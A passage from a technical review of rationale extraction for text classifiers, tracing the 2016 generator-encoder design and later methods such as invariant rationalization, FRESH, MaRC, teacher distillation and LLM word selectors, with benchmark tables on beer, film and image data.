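| Appearance | 30 | 26.3% | 12.6% | 54.0% |
| Aroma | 10 | 30.3% | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 42.7% |
| Aroma | 30 | 40.0% | 33.0% | 44.7% |
| Palate | 10 | 28.2% | 14.2% | 32.8% |
| Palate | 20 | 19.8% | 20.7% | 44.0% |
| Palate | 30 | 19.2% | 22.0% | 26.5% |

The environment-aware encoder raised precision over the 2016 design in all nine comparisons, although validation accuracy never rose by more than 3.6 points. The complement predictor was much less reliable. It rewards the generator for selecting everything that predicts the label, which includes remarks about the wrong aspects when the aspects are correlated.

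Even the new model chose more than half its words from the wrong sentences in seven of the nine cases. The method also needs the data to be divided into suitable environments. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* objects that this requires prior knowledge of the misleading features, and that the method can't deal with features nobody has thought of. In the beer experiment, this knowledge came from the ratings of the other aspects, which Lei and colleagues had also needed to build their subsets. Dividing the data by brand would avoid that requirement, but the paper only suggests doing so.

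### Changing the comparison

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* replaces the generator's objective. Its encoder learns to predict the label from both the full text and the rationale, and its generator minimises the difference between the two predictions:

$$D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\ \|\ P(Y \mid R)\big)$$

This is closer to the definition of sufficiency than the 2016 cost function is. With ideal networks, though, it is the same criterion as before, because the divergence averaged over all texts equals $I(Y;X) - I(Y;R)$ and the generator can't change the first term. Any improvement must therefore come from how training proceeds. One likely source is that the encoder also trains on full texts, so it can't specialise entirely in a poor selection.

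*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* instead judges a selection by what is left after removing it. With $R^c$ for the unselected words, the generator maximises

$$D_{KL}\big(P(Y \mid X)\ \|\ P(Y \mid R^c)\big)$$

Suppose the label is about smell. If the remarks about smell stay in the text, removing the remarks about taste changes the prediction no more than removing some neutral words would. Training therefore rewards the generator only for removing the remarks about smell, and no longer favors misleading correlates such as the remarks about taste.

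On the original beer collection, with about 10% of the words selected, the F1 scores were as follows:

| Aspect | 2016 design | Matching the full-text prediction | Judging by the leftover words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 60.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Aroma | 43.5 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Palate | 52.4 | 53.1 | 63.5 |

These scores don't measure one drawback of the second method. Its encoder trains on full texts and on leftover words, but never on the rationale. Its predictions therefore don't come from the rationale alone, and the method no longer guarantees that unselected words can't affect the encoder.

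The argument also assumes that the remarks about smell contain everything in the review that bears on the smell label. The review from the smoky bar is a counterexample, because "a malty cherry whiff" doesn't determine the label by itself and the rest of the review helps to determine it.

### When part of the evidence is enough

*Breaking Free from MMI* raises an objection that would apply even if no aspects were correlated. It gives the example of a restaurant review, "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much". Either clause alone shows that the review is positive, so once the generator has selected one, adding the other barely lowers the loss.

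With $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the two clauses, the information they provide together is

$$I(Y; R_1, R_2) = I(Y; R_1) + I(Y; R_2 \mid R_1)$$

Suppose each clause matches the label 90% of the time and their errors are independent. The first clause provides 0.53 bits of information about the label, but the second adds only 0.21. The encoder's output function, $\sigma$, further reduces the second clause's effect. If each clause adds 2 to the input of $\sigma$, the first raises the probability of a positive label from 0.50 to 0.88, and the second only to 0.98.

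Adding words to a rationale doesn't always bring diminishing returns. "Not" and "good" each provide little evidence about whether a review is negative, but together they provide a lot. The paper acknowledges that the second part of a rationale can be worth more once the first is included.

The effect on the rationale depends on how the model controls length. If the loss penalizes each selected word, as in the 2016 paper, the model may drop the second clause. The rationale would still meet that paper's requirements, because one clause is short and sufficient. If the model is instead trained to select a fixed share of the words, it has to select others to reach that share, and the loss does little to favor the second clause over irrelevant words.

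To measure the effect, the researchers trained the 2016 design on beer reviews labelled for aroma. They then gave its encoder the words that people had marked, with some replaced by random words from elsewhere in the same review. As the share of marked words rose, accuracy improved and the loss fell, but both changed more slowly once the share passed about 60%. Nearly all of the annotated beer reviews are positive, which makes them a weak basis for this test, but the researchers also took the measurements on two sets of hotel reviews, which are better balanced.

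One quantity did not level off. This was the size of the encoder's internal representation, the vector $\mathrm{Enc}(R)$ from which it computes its prediction. Its length, or norm, grew faster as the share of marked words increased. The researchers therefore trained the generator to minimise

$$-\log \|\mathrm{Enc}(R)\|_2$$

The encoder still trains on cross-entropy. A trained network should respond strongly to the kinds of input it has learned to use and weakly to others. The paper illustrates this with a small layer that has four inputs, the fourth of which isn't connected to any output. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) produces (1, 1, 1), with a norm of about 1.73, while (0, 0, 0, 1) produces only zeros.

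The paper also offers a proof that the norm grows in proportion to the share of real evidence, so the last part of the evidence adds as much to the norm as the first. The proof assumes that useful information is spread evenly over all entries of the input, which the researchers admit may not be true.

They compared three objectives for the generator, selecting about 15% of the words and averaging F1 over five runs:

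| Aspect | Cross-entropy | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer: aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel: service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The gains for appearance and cleanliness are much larger than the usual variation between runs. For aroma, cross-entropy alone had a standard deviation of 10.4 points, so a difference of 2.9 could be due to chance, but the norm reduced it to 1.1. Combining the objectives worked best in every case. The researchers attribute this to cross-entropy guiding the generator better early in training, when it has found little of the evidence, and the norm guiding it better later.

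The method also worked on photographs of birds, where the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. F1 against the birds' outlines rose from 35.0 to 49.1, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 86.5%. In one example, the 2016 design selected a small part of the bird and a large area of water.

However, the norm objective does not distinguish words that justify a label from words that merely correlate with it. If the encoder has learned to predict the appearance label from praise for the smell, that praise should also produce a large representation. The objective addresses incomplete rationales and helps with misleading ones only indirectly, if at all.

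### Explaining a model or explaining a dataset

So far, "the right words" has meant the words a person would give as the reason for the label. But a remark about the wrong aspect is still a faithful rationale if the model relied on it. *Invariant Rationalization* concedes that such rationales "may still be faithfully reporting the model's behavior". A doctor checking a model's forecast needs to know if the model took this kind of shortcut.

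In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose. They studied Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. One way of calculating them credits only features that the model uses, while another also credits features correlated with those. For a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, the second method gave some credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

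Chen and colleagues prefer the first method for a rejected loan applicant. They trained a model to predict defaults, then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with those given the most credit. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the first method's ranking. They prefer the second method for finding the genes behind a drug response. They used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. A sparse linear model may pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so the second method recovered more of the 40 by spreading credit across the group.

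Later papers on rationales often treat the 2016 design as a way to explain the data. *Breaking Free from MMI* calls it "data-centric", meaning that it explains how a text relates to its label, not why a particular model gave its output. Lei and colleagues, however, presented rationales as justifications for a model's predictions. Praise for a beer's smell doesn't explain why the beer got five stars for appearance, but it may be what led a model to predict that rating.

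The two aims conflict less here than with Shapley values, because the 2016 design doesn't explain an existing model. Adding environments or changing the objective produces a different model, whose encoder receives different words. The choice is then which model to build, and a model that predicts appearance from remarks about appearance can satisfy both aims.

The conflict returns if we try to explain an existing classifier by training a generator and a new encoder to predict its outputs. Suppose the classifier relies only on remarks about smell. Remarks about taste would still help to predict its outputs, so the generator could select them and the new encoder could learn to use them. The rationale would then misrepresent the classifier, even though it correctly showed which words the new encoder used. Maximising mutual information therefore doesn't guarantee a faithful account of any model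 except the encoder trained with the generator.

A bad-looking rationale can be useful with that encoder. In the film-review experiment, the 2016 design kept selecting a comma that the researchers had planted. A comma doesn't explain why someone liked a film, but a developer who saw it in rationale after rationale would have good reason to check the training data.

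## Why did later work keep this structure?

By 2021, researchers had found serious faults in the 2016 design, including codes, interlocking and rationales about the wrong aspect. Most still kept a generator that selects words and an encoder that predicts from the selection, and changed one part at a time. Dai and Goebel's 2026 model has the same structure but uses different networks, mask sampling and length penalty.

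### What made it easy to build on

The generator passes only a mask to the encoder, so researchers can replace either network without changing the other. Dai and Goebel built their models from three sizes of BERT for text and three sizes of ViT (vision transformer) for images, and used the same training method for all of them.

Replacing a network is easy, but the new one may not work well. BERT can evidently work in this design, but the result depends heavily on the set-up. Some papers reported F1 scores of 20% to 28% for the 2016 design with BERT on beer reviews. *You Only Forward Once* (Jiang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) reported 71.2% for appearance, 64.7% for aroma and 69.1% for palate with its own BERT version, but only 17% to 20% when the generator and encoder shared one BERT.

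Training also needs only ordinary labels, so researchers can use almost any collection of labelled texts. Marked rationales can still help. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Pinter and colleagues added them when training the 2016 design on two tasks. Predictions improved considerably for reports of clinical trials, but not for a reading-comprehension task.

A third attraction is that the exclusion guarantee can be stated in one sentence. Jiang and colleagues write that "any unselected input is guaranteed to have no contribution to the prediction". This is strictly true only of the encoder, but it holds however complicated the encoder is. Neither attention weights nor LIME offers a similar guarantee.

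Finally, Lei and colleagues had published their code, and other groups could compute precision on the same prepared reviews and sentence labels. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt the design for the original rating task and reached precisions of 94.8% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.5% for palate. All three are within two points of the original scores, a closer match than the rebuild in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. A group with a new idea could therefore measure any improvement against a known result.

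Later work also kept this structure partly out of convention, most clearly in the continued use of the beer reviews despite their weaknesses as a test of explanations. Researchers need older scores to compare a new method with, and many of those scores are on the beer reviews. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues were still comparing their method with scores that Chang and colleagues had published in 2019 for the 2016 design.

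The shared beer review data doesn't explain why later work kept the structure, because some papers used one without the other. Jain and colleagues kept a separate selector and classifier but didn't use the beer reviews, while Jiang and colleagues used the reviews but dropped the two networks.

### New samplers and a new objective

Some papers changed only how the model draws a mask. Bastings and colleagues' stretched continuous distribution raised precision for palate to 89.8%, from 80.5% in their reimplementation of the original model. *SPECTRA* (2021) replaces the random draw with a deterministic search for the highest-scoring mask. It uses *LP-SparseMAP*, an optimisation method from Niculae and Martins (2020) that sets most entries to zero but still allows backpropagation.

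Other work changed the objective. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the usual length penalty with one based on the information bottleneck, which weighs how much a rationale reveals about the label against how much of the text it keeps. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and length.

### A generator for each class

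A review that praises a beer's foam and complains about its colour contains evidence for both labels, but the 2016 design selects only one rationale. Chang and colleagues train a separate generator to select the evidence for each label. A user can then read the evidence for "positive" and for "negative" without knowing which label is correct.

Each generator is trained on both positive and negative reviews. The positive generator learns to select evidence for a positive label from positive reviews, and to find equally convincing evidence in negative ones. A third network, the *discriminator*, receives only the selected words and predicts which kind of review they came from. The positive generator is trained to make that prediction correct for positive reviews and wrong for negative ones.

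Chang and colleagues analyse this game for texts treated as unordered collections of words that occur independently. Let $p$ be the share of positive reviews from which the generator selects a particular word, and $q$ the share of negative reviews that contain it. The best strategy for fooling the discriminator is to select the word from a share of negative reviews equal to

$$\min\{p,\ q\}$$

Suppose "frothy" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the generator selects it whenever it appears in a positive review, the deception can select it in only 5% of negative ones. With equal numbers of each kind of review, the discriminator can assign a probability of 0.30/0.35 = 86% that a selected "frothy" came from a positive one. A full stop appears in nearly every review, so the deception can match any pattern of selecting it, and a selected full stop doesn't help the discriminator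 tell the classes apart.

Chang and colleagues conclude that their design can't degenerate. But the analysis ignores word order, so it doesn't rule out codes based on position.

They tested the method on Amazon reviews that list pros and cons separately, so that a program could identify the evidence for each side. With about 20% of the words selected, F1 for the correct label was 43.6% on books and 46.4% on electronics, compared with 29.5% and 31.3% for the 2016 design. On beer reviews, F1 rose less, from 56.2% to 59.9% for appearance and from 47.5% to 50.9% for palate, and it fell from 57.3% to 40.1% for aroma.

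One review that was positive about a beer's appearance shows a weakness of arguing for both sides. The case for a high rating was "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention". The case for a low rating was "really light body like water". The reviewer apparently had no complaint about the beer's looks, so the generator selected one about how it feels.

*Rationalization through Concepts* (Antognini and Faltings, 2021) also uses several masks, but each one covers a topic, or "concept", instead of a label. Its model, ConRAT, selects a passage of fixed length for each concept, determines whether the review discusses that concept, and adds up the passages' contributions to the prediction. ConRAT was trained only on overall ratings, yet its concepts matched aspects that people had labelled. When Antognini and Faltings let the masks vary in length, as in the 2016 design, the results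 were much worse. They suspect that a single label provided too little guidance for training under so many constraints.

### Selecting first and training the classifier afterwards

Jain and colleagues avoid interlocking by training in stages, in a method they call FRESH:

1. They train an ordinary BERT classifier on full texts.
2. They score each word by that classifier's attention weights or gradients, then keep either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage.
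3. They train a new classifier on these extracts alone.

The word scores don't need to be faithful to the first classifier, because the method discards that classifier's predictions. As with the 2016 encoder, words left out of the rationale cannot affect the second classifier's prediction.

The table compares the best version of FRESH with the best version of the 2016 design, both using BERT. The scores are average F1 for predicting the label, with the range over five random seeds in brackets.

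| Task | Words selected | Full text | 2016 design | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 20% | 90 | 74 (47–84) | 81 (80–82) |
| News topics | 20% | 94 | 92 (90–92) | 91 (90–91) |
| Clinical trial results | 10% | 73 | 53 (45–56) | 68 (59–73) |
| Whole film reviews | 30% | 95 | 87 (80–91) | 94 (93–95) |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 68 | 64 (61–65) | 67 (66–67) |

FRESH was clearly better on three tasks and usually varied less between runs. The comparison slightly favours FRESH, because its results were chosen from four versions and those of the 2016 design from only two. The 2016 design also tended to select either all of the text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to the target length before making predictions. Its encoder may therefore have received extracts unlike those it was trained on.

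The extracts helped human readers less. Workers on Mechanical Turk guessed the labels of 100 film reviews from extracts of about 30% of the text. They were right 92% of the time with extracts from FRESH, 88% with extracts from the 2016 design and 84% with random extracts. On reading comprehension, the figures were 69%, 57% and 65%. Readers given the words that people had marked were right 99% of the time on the reviews and 87% on reading comprehension.

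Training in stages also removes the incentive to develop a code, since the selections are final before the second classifier starts to learn. A code could still arise by accident if the first classifier's word scores depend on its prediction. The pattern of selected words may then reveal that prediction, and the second classifier can learn to recognise the pattern. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain why their method selected a particular rationale.

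### Learning to select from a larger model

Dai and Goebel keep joint training but give a small model a larger one to imitate. The small model, or student, minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{own} + (1-\alpha)\left[\lambda_R \sum_t D_{KL}\big(s_t^{T}\,\|\,s_t^{S}\big) + \tau^2 D_{KL}\big(\hat{y}^{T}\,\|\,\hat{y}^{S}\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{own}$ is the usual loss for prediction and length. The terms in brackets measure how far the student's selection probabilities $s_t$ and predictions $\hat{y}$ are from the teacher's, with $T$ for the teacher and $S$ for the student. They set $\alpha$ to 0.3, so the student still learns partly from the labels. As the temperature $\tau$ falls, the student moves from imitating the teacher's rough preferences to imitating its definite choices.

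For images, the model selects patches instead of words. The 15% target allows about 29 of the 196 patches in each image. The film-review models select about 10% of the words. Dai and Goebel sorted the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 10 and 20 classes, respectively. The table shows accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Task and student | Whole input | Rationale, no teacher | Rationale, with teacher |
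|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small ViT | 98.1% | 88.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10, tiny ViT | 96.8% | 79.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-100, small ViT | 94.4% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-100, tiny ViT | 90.3% | 64.5% | 77.7% |
| Film reviews, small BERT | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |

Without a teacher, the smaller networks lost much more accuracy than the largest one on the image tasks when they had to select patches. On CIFAR-10, the largest ViT's accuracy fell two points, from 98.4% to 96.4%, while the tiny ViT's fell 17 points. With a teacher, the tiny ViT recovered most of that loss.

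Further tests suggest that choosing the patches is the hard part. On CIFAR-10, the small ViT reached 96.7% when it imitated only the teacher's selections. When it imitated only the teacher's predictions, it reached 70.2%, worse than with no teacher. With another small ViT as the teacher, it reached 91.1%, so some of the gain comes from more stable training, but most depends on having a better teacher.

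Dai and Goebel acknowledge that jointly trained networks can develop a code, but argue that imitation limits the student's freedom to invent its own.

They describe their work as the first use of knowledge distillation, or learning from a teacher model, in rationale extraction. But ConRAT already had an optional teacher in 2021. That teacher read the full text, and ConRAT learned only to match its predictions. Their work is new in imitating a teacher's masks, which the tests show is the more useful part.

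### Explaining a classifier without a generator

Brinner and Zarrieß's *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) challenges joint training more directly. Their method, MaRC, first published in 2023, needs no generator. It takes an already trained classifier and searches for the best mask for one text at a time.

The mask values $m_t$ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With $x_t$ for a word's vector and $b$ for that of a padding token, which BERT has learned to treat as empty filler, MaRC builds two altered texts:

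$$\tilde{x}_t = m_t x_t + (1-m_t)b, \qquad \tilde{x}^c_t = (1-m_t)x_t + m_t b$$

The input $\tilde{x}$ keeps the rationale and fades out everything else, and $\tilde{x}^c$ does the reverse. Gradient descent adjusts the mask until the classifier is confident of the label given $\tilde{x}$ but not given $\tilde{x}^c$, with a penalty for large masks. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

To select phrases, MaRC gives each word a score $w_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$ that spreads the score to its neighbours:

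$$m_j = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i \exp\left(-\frac{(i-j)^2}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

A word with a score of 4 and a width of 4 adds about 3.1 to the next word's total, 1.5 to the second word's and 0.4 to the third's. Another penalty encourages large widths. The 2016 contiguity term only penalises switches between selected and unselected words, whereas this formula makes the totals of neighbouring words rise and fall together.

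On film reviews, MaRC matched the words people had marked better than LIME did (F1 of 47.3% against 43.6%). MaRC's F1 fell to 39.6% without the requirement on the leftover words. Its comprehensiveness score was 0.518, slightly above LIME's 0.496. A method that estimates Shapley values by adding words in random order scored much higher, at 0.728, but its selections were scattered, and MaRC matched whole marked passages about twice as well.

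MaRC explains the original classifier's prediction, so the classifier loses no accuracy. However, the prediction still depends on the full text, and its search for a rationale takes two to three minutes per text with BERT. Explaining 10,000 reviews one after another would take about two to three weeks, while a trained generator needs only one pass through each review.

### One network that marks its own evidence

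Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, remove the long search by training a transformer to produce the masks itself. The same network classifies the full text, produces a mask for each class, and then judges the two altered texts that each mask creates. For a correct label $c$, the training objective is

$$H_c(y, M(x)) + H_c(y, M(\tilde{x})) + \max\{M_c(\tilde{x}^c) - a,\ 0\} + \text{penalties on the mask}$$

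where $M$ is the network and $M_c$ is the probability it gives to label $c$. The third term is zero once this probability is at most $a$ for the text without the rationale.

Training uses the classifier's predictions on the altered texts only to improve the masks, not to improve the classifier on those texts. The classifier therefore can't start interlocking by adapting to a poor selection. The masks also take continuous values, so training needs neither REINFORCE nor random sampling.

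Brinner and Zarrieß compared this network with MaRC and the 2016 design on film reviews and on abstracts from invasion biology, where the task was to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. To measure agreement with human annotations, they had each method select as many words as people had marked.

| Method | Films: label F1 | Films: agreement F1 | Films: compre&shy;hensiveness | Abstracts: label F1 | Abstracts: agreement F1 | Abstracts: compre&shy;hensiveness |
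|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | – | 31.2 | 0.238 | – | 22.2 | 0.191 |
| 2016 design | 93.0 | 50.8 | 0.210 | 75.3 | 27.0 | 0.367 |
| MaRC | 96.5 | 42.3 | 0.478 | 77.6 | 35.1 | 0.459 |
| Single network | 97.5 | 54.4 | 0.851 | 77.7 | 41.6 | 0.697 |

MaRC had mixed results against joint training. The 2016 design's rationales matched human rationales better on film reviews, while MaRC's matched them better on the abstracts. Some abstracts address several hypotheses, which disadvantages a model with only one mask per text. MaRC had much higher comprehensiveness on film reviews, but the 2016 design had better sufficiency scores on both datasets, which is expected because its encoder trains on rationales.

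The single network had the best agreement and comprehensiveness scores of the four. Its comprehensiveness scores need some caution, because its training objective rewards nearly what they measure. Comprehensiveness scores also depend on each model's own classifier, so they reflect more than which words the model selected.

This network predicts from the full text, so it can't guarantee that the unselected words had no effect on the prediction. Jiang and colleagues also give up this guarantee, but in a different way. Their model passes a whole review through the first layers of BERT, then removes words and uses only the rest in the later layers. The remaining words' vectors can already contain information from the removed ones. With 11% to 13% of the words selected, the model's F1 scores on beer reviews were between 79% and 80% for all three aspects, well above those of their BERT version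 of the 2016 design.

To check how much information these rationales contain, Jiang and colleagues trained a new BERT classifier on the selected words alone. It was 86.8% accurate for appearance, compared with 90.1% for one trained on full reviews and 75.9% for always choosing the more common label. This shows that the selected words are nearly enough to predict the rating, though it doesn't restore the guarantee for the original model.

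### Beyond text, and with large language models

A mask can select parts of any input, and images are the best tested after text. Brinner and Zarrieß also applied MaRC to 500 photographs. On two image classifiers, it had the best sufficiency scores of the methods they tested, but not the best comprehensiveness scores. For one animal, MaRC selected only the head and tail when its objective was to distinguish the correct class from all others. When they changed the objective to favour anything that indicated the class, it selected much more of the animal.

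Graphs are a natural extension, because a mask could select the links between objects that matter for a prediction. Dai and Goebel suggested adapting their teacher method to relational graphs but did not test this.

They also give a hypothetical example in which a model might learn to predict cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. As with the planted comma in the film reviews, a developer who saw the name in the rationale could recognize the problem, remove hospital names from the reports and train the model again. The example doesn't show how often rationales would reveal such problems in practice.

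Researchers have tested this structure much less with large language models. In their comparison with Llama, Liu and colleagues asked the model to quote its evidence but did not restrict its input. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, come closer to this structure by adding a word selector to Llama 3.1 8B, which they had fine-tuned to detect moral language in posts and news articles. The selector gives each word a probability of being part of a rationale, and a penalty discourages large differences between the probabilities of neighbouring words.

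Unlike the 2016 generator, this selector learns from rationales that people have marked, in a collection of 3,245 tweets. It also doesn't exclude any words. With $a^{base}$ for the language model's attention weights and $a^{rat}$ for weights based on the selector's probabilities, the classifier combines the word vectors using

$$a = (1-\beta)\,a^{base} + \beta\,a^{rat}$$

where training sets $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Every word can still contribute through the first term, and each word's vector already contains information about its context.

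The marked rationales greatly improved the explanations. Agreement with people rose from an F1 of 12% to 63%, and comprehensiveness rose from 0.04 to 0.25. Classification improved less, from 65% to 69% on Reddit comments and from 60% to 67% on short moral scenarios, with no change on news articles. But these results don't show whether a language model of this size could learn to select words from ordinary labels alone, or predict well from only those words.

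Joint training at that scale would also take a lot of compute, because the encoder has to process a new selection every time the generator draws a mask. A commercial model that accepts only text doesn't expose its gradients, which rules out Gumbel-softmax. A small generator could in principle learn to select words for such a model through REINFORCE, but only from noisy feedback.
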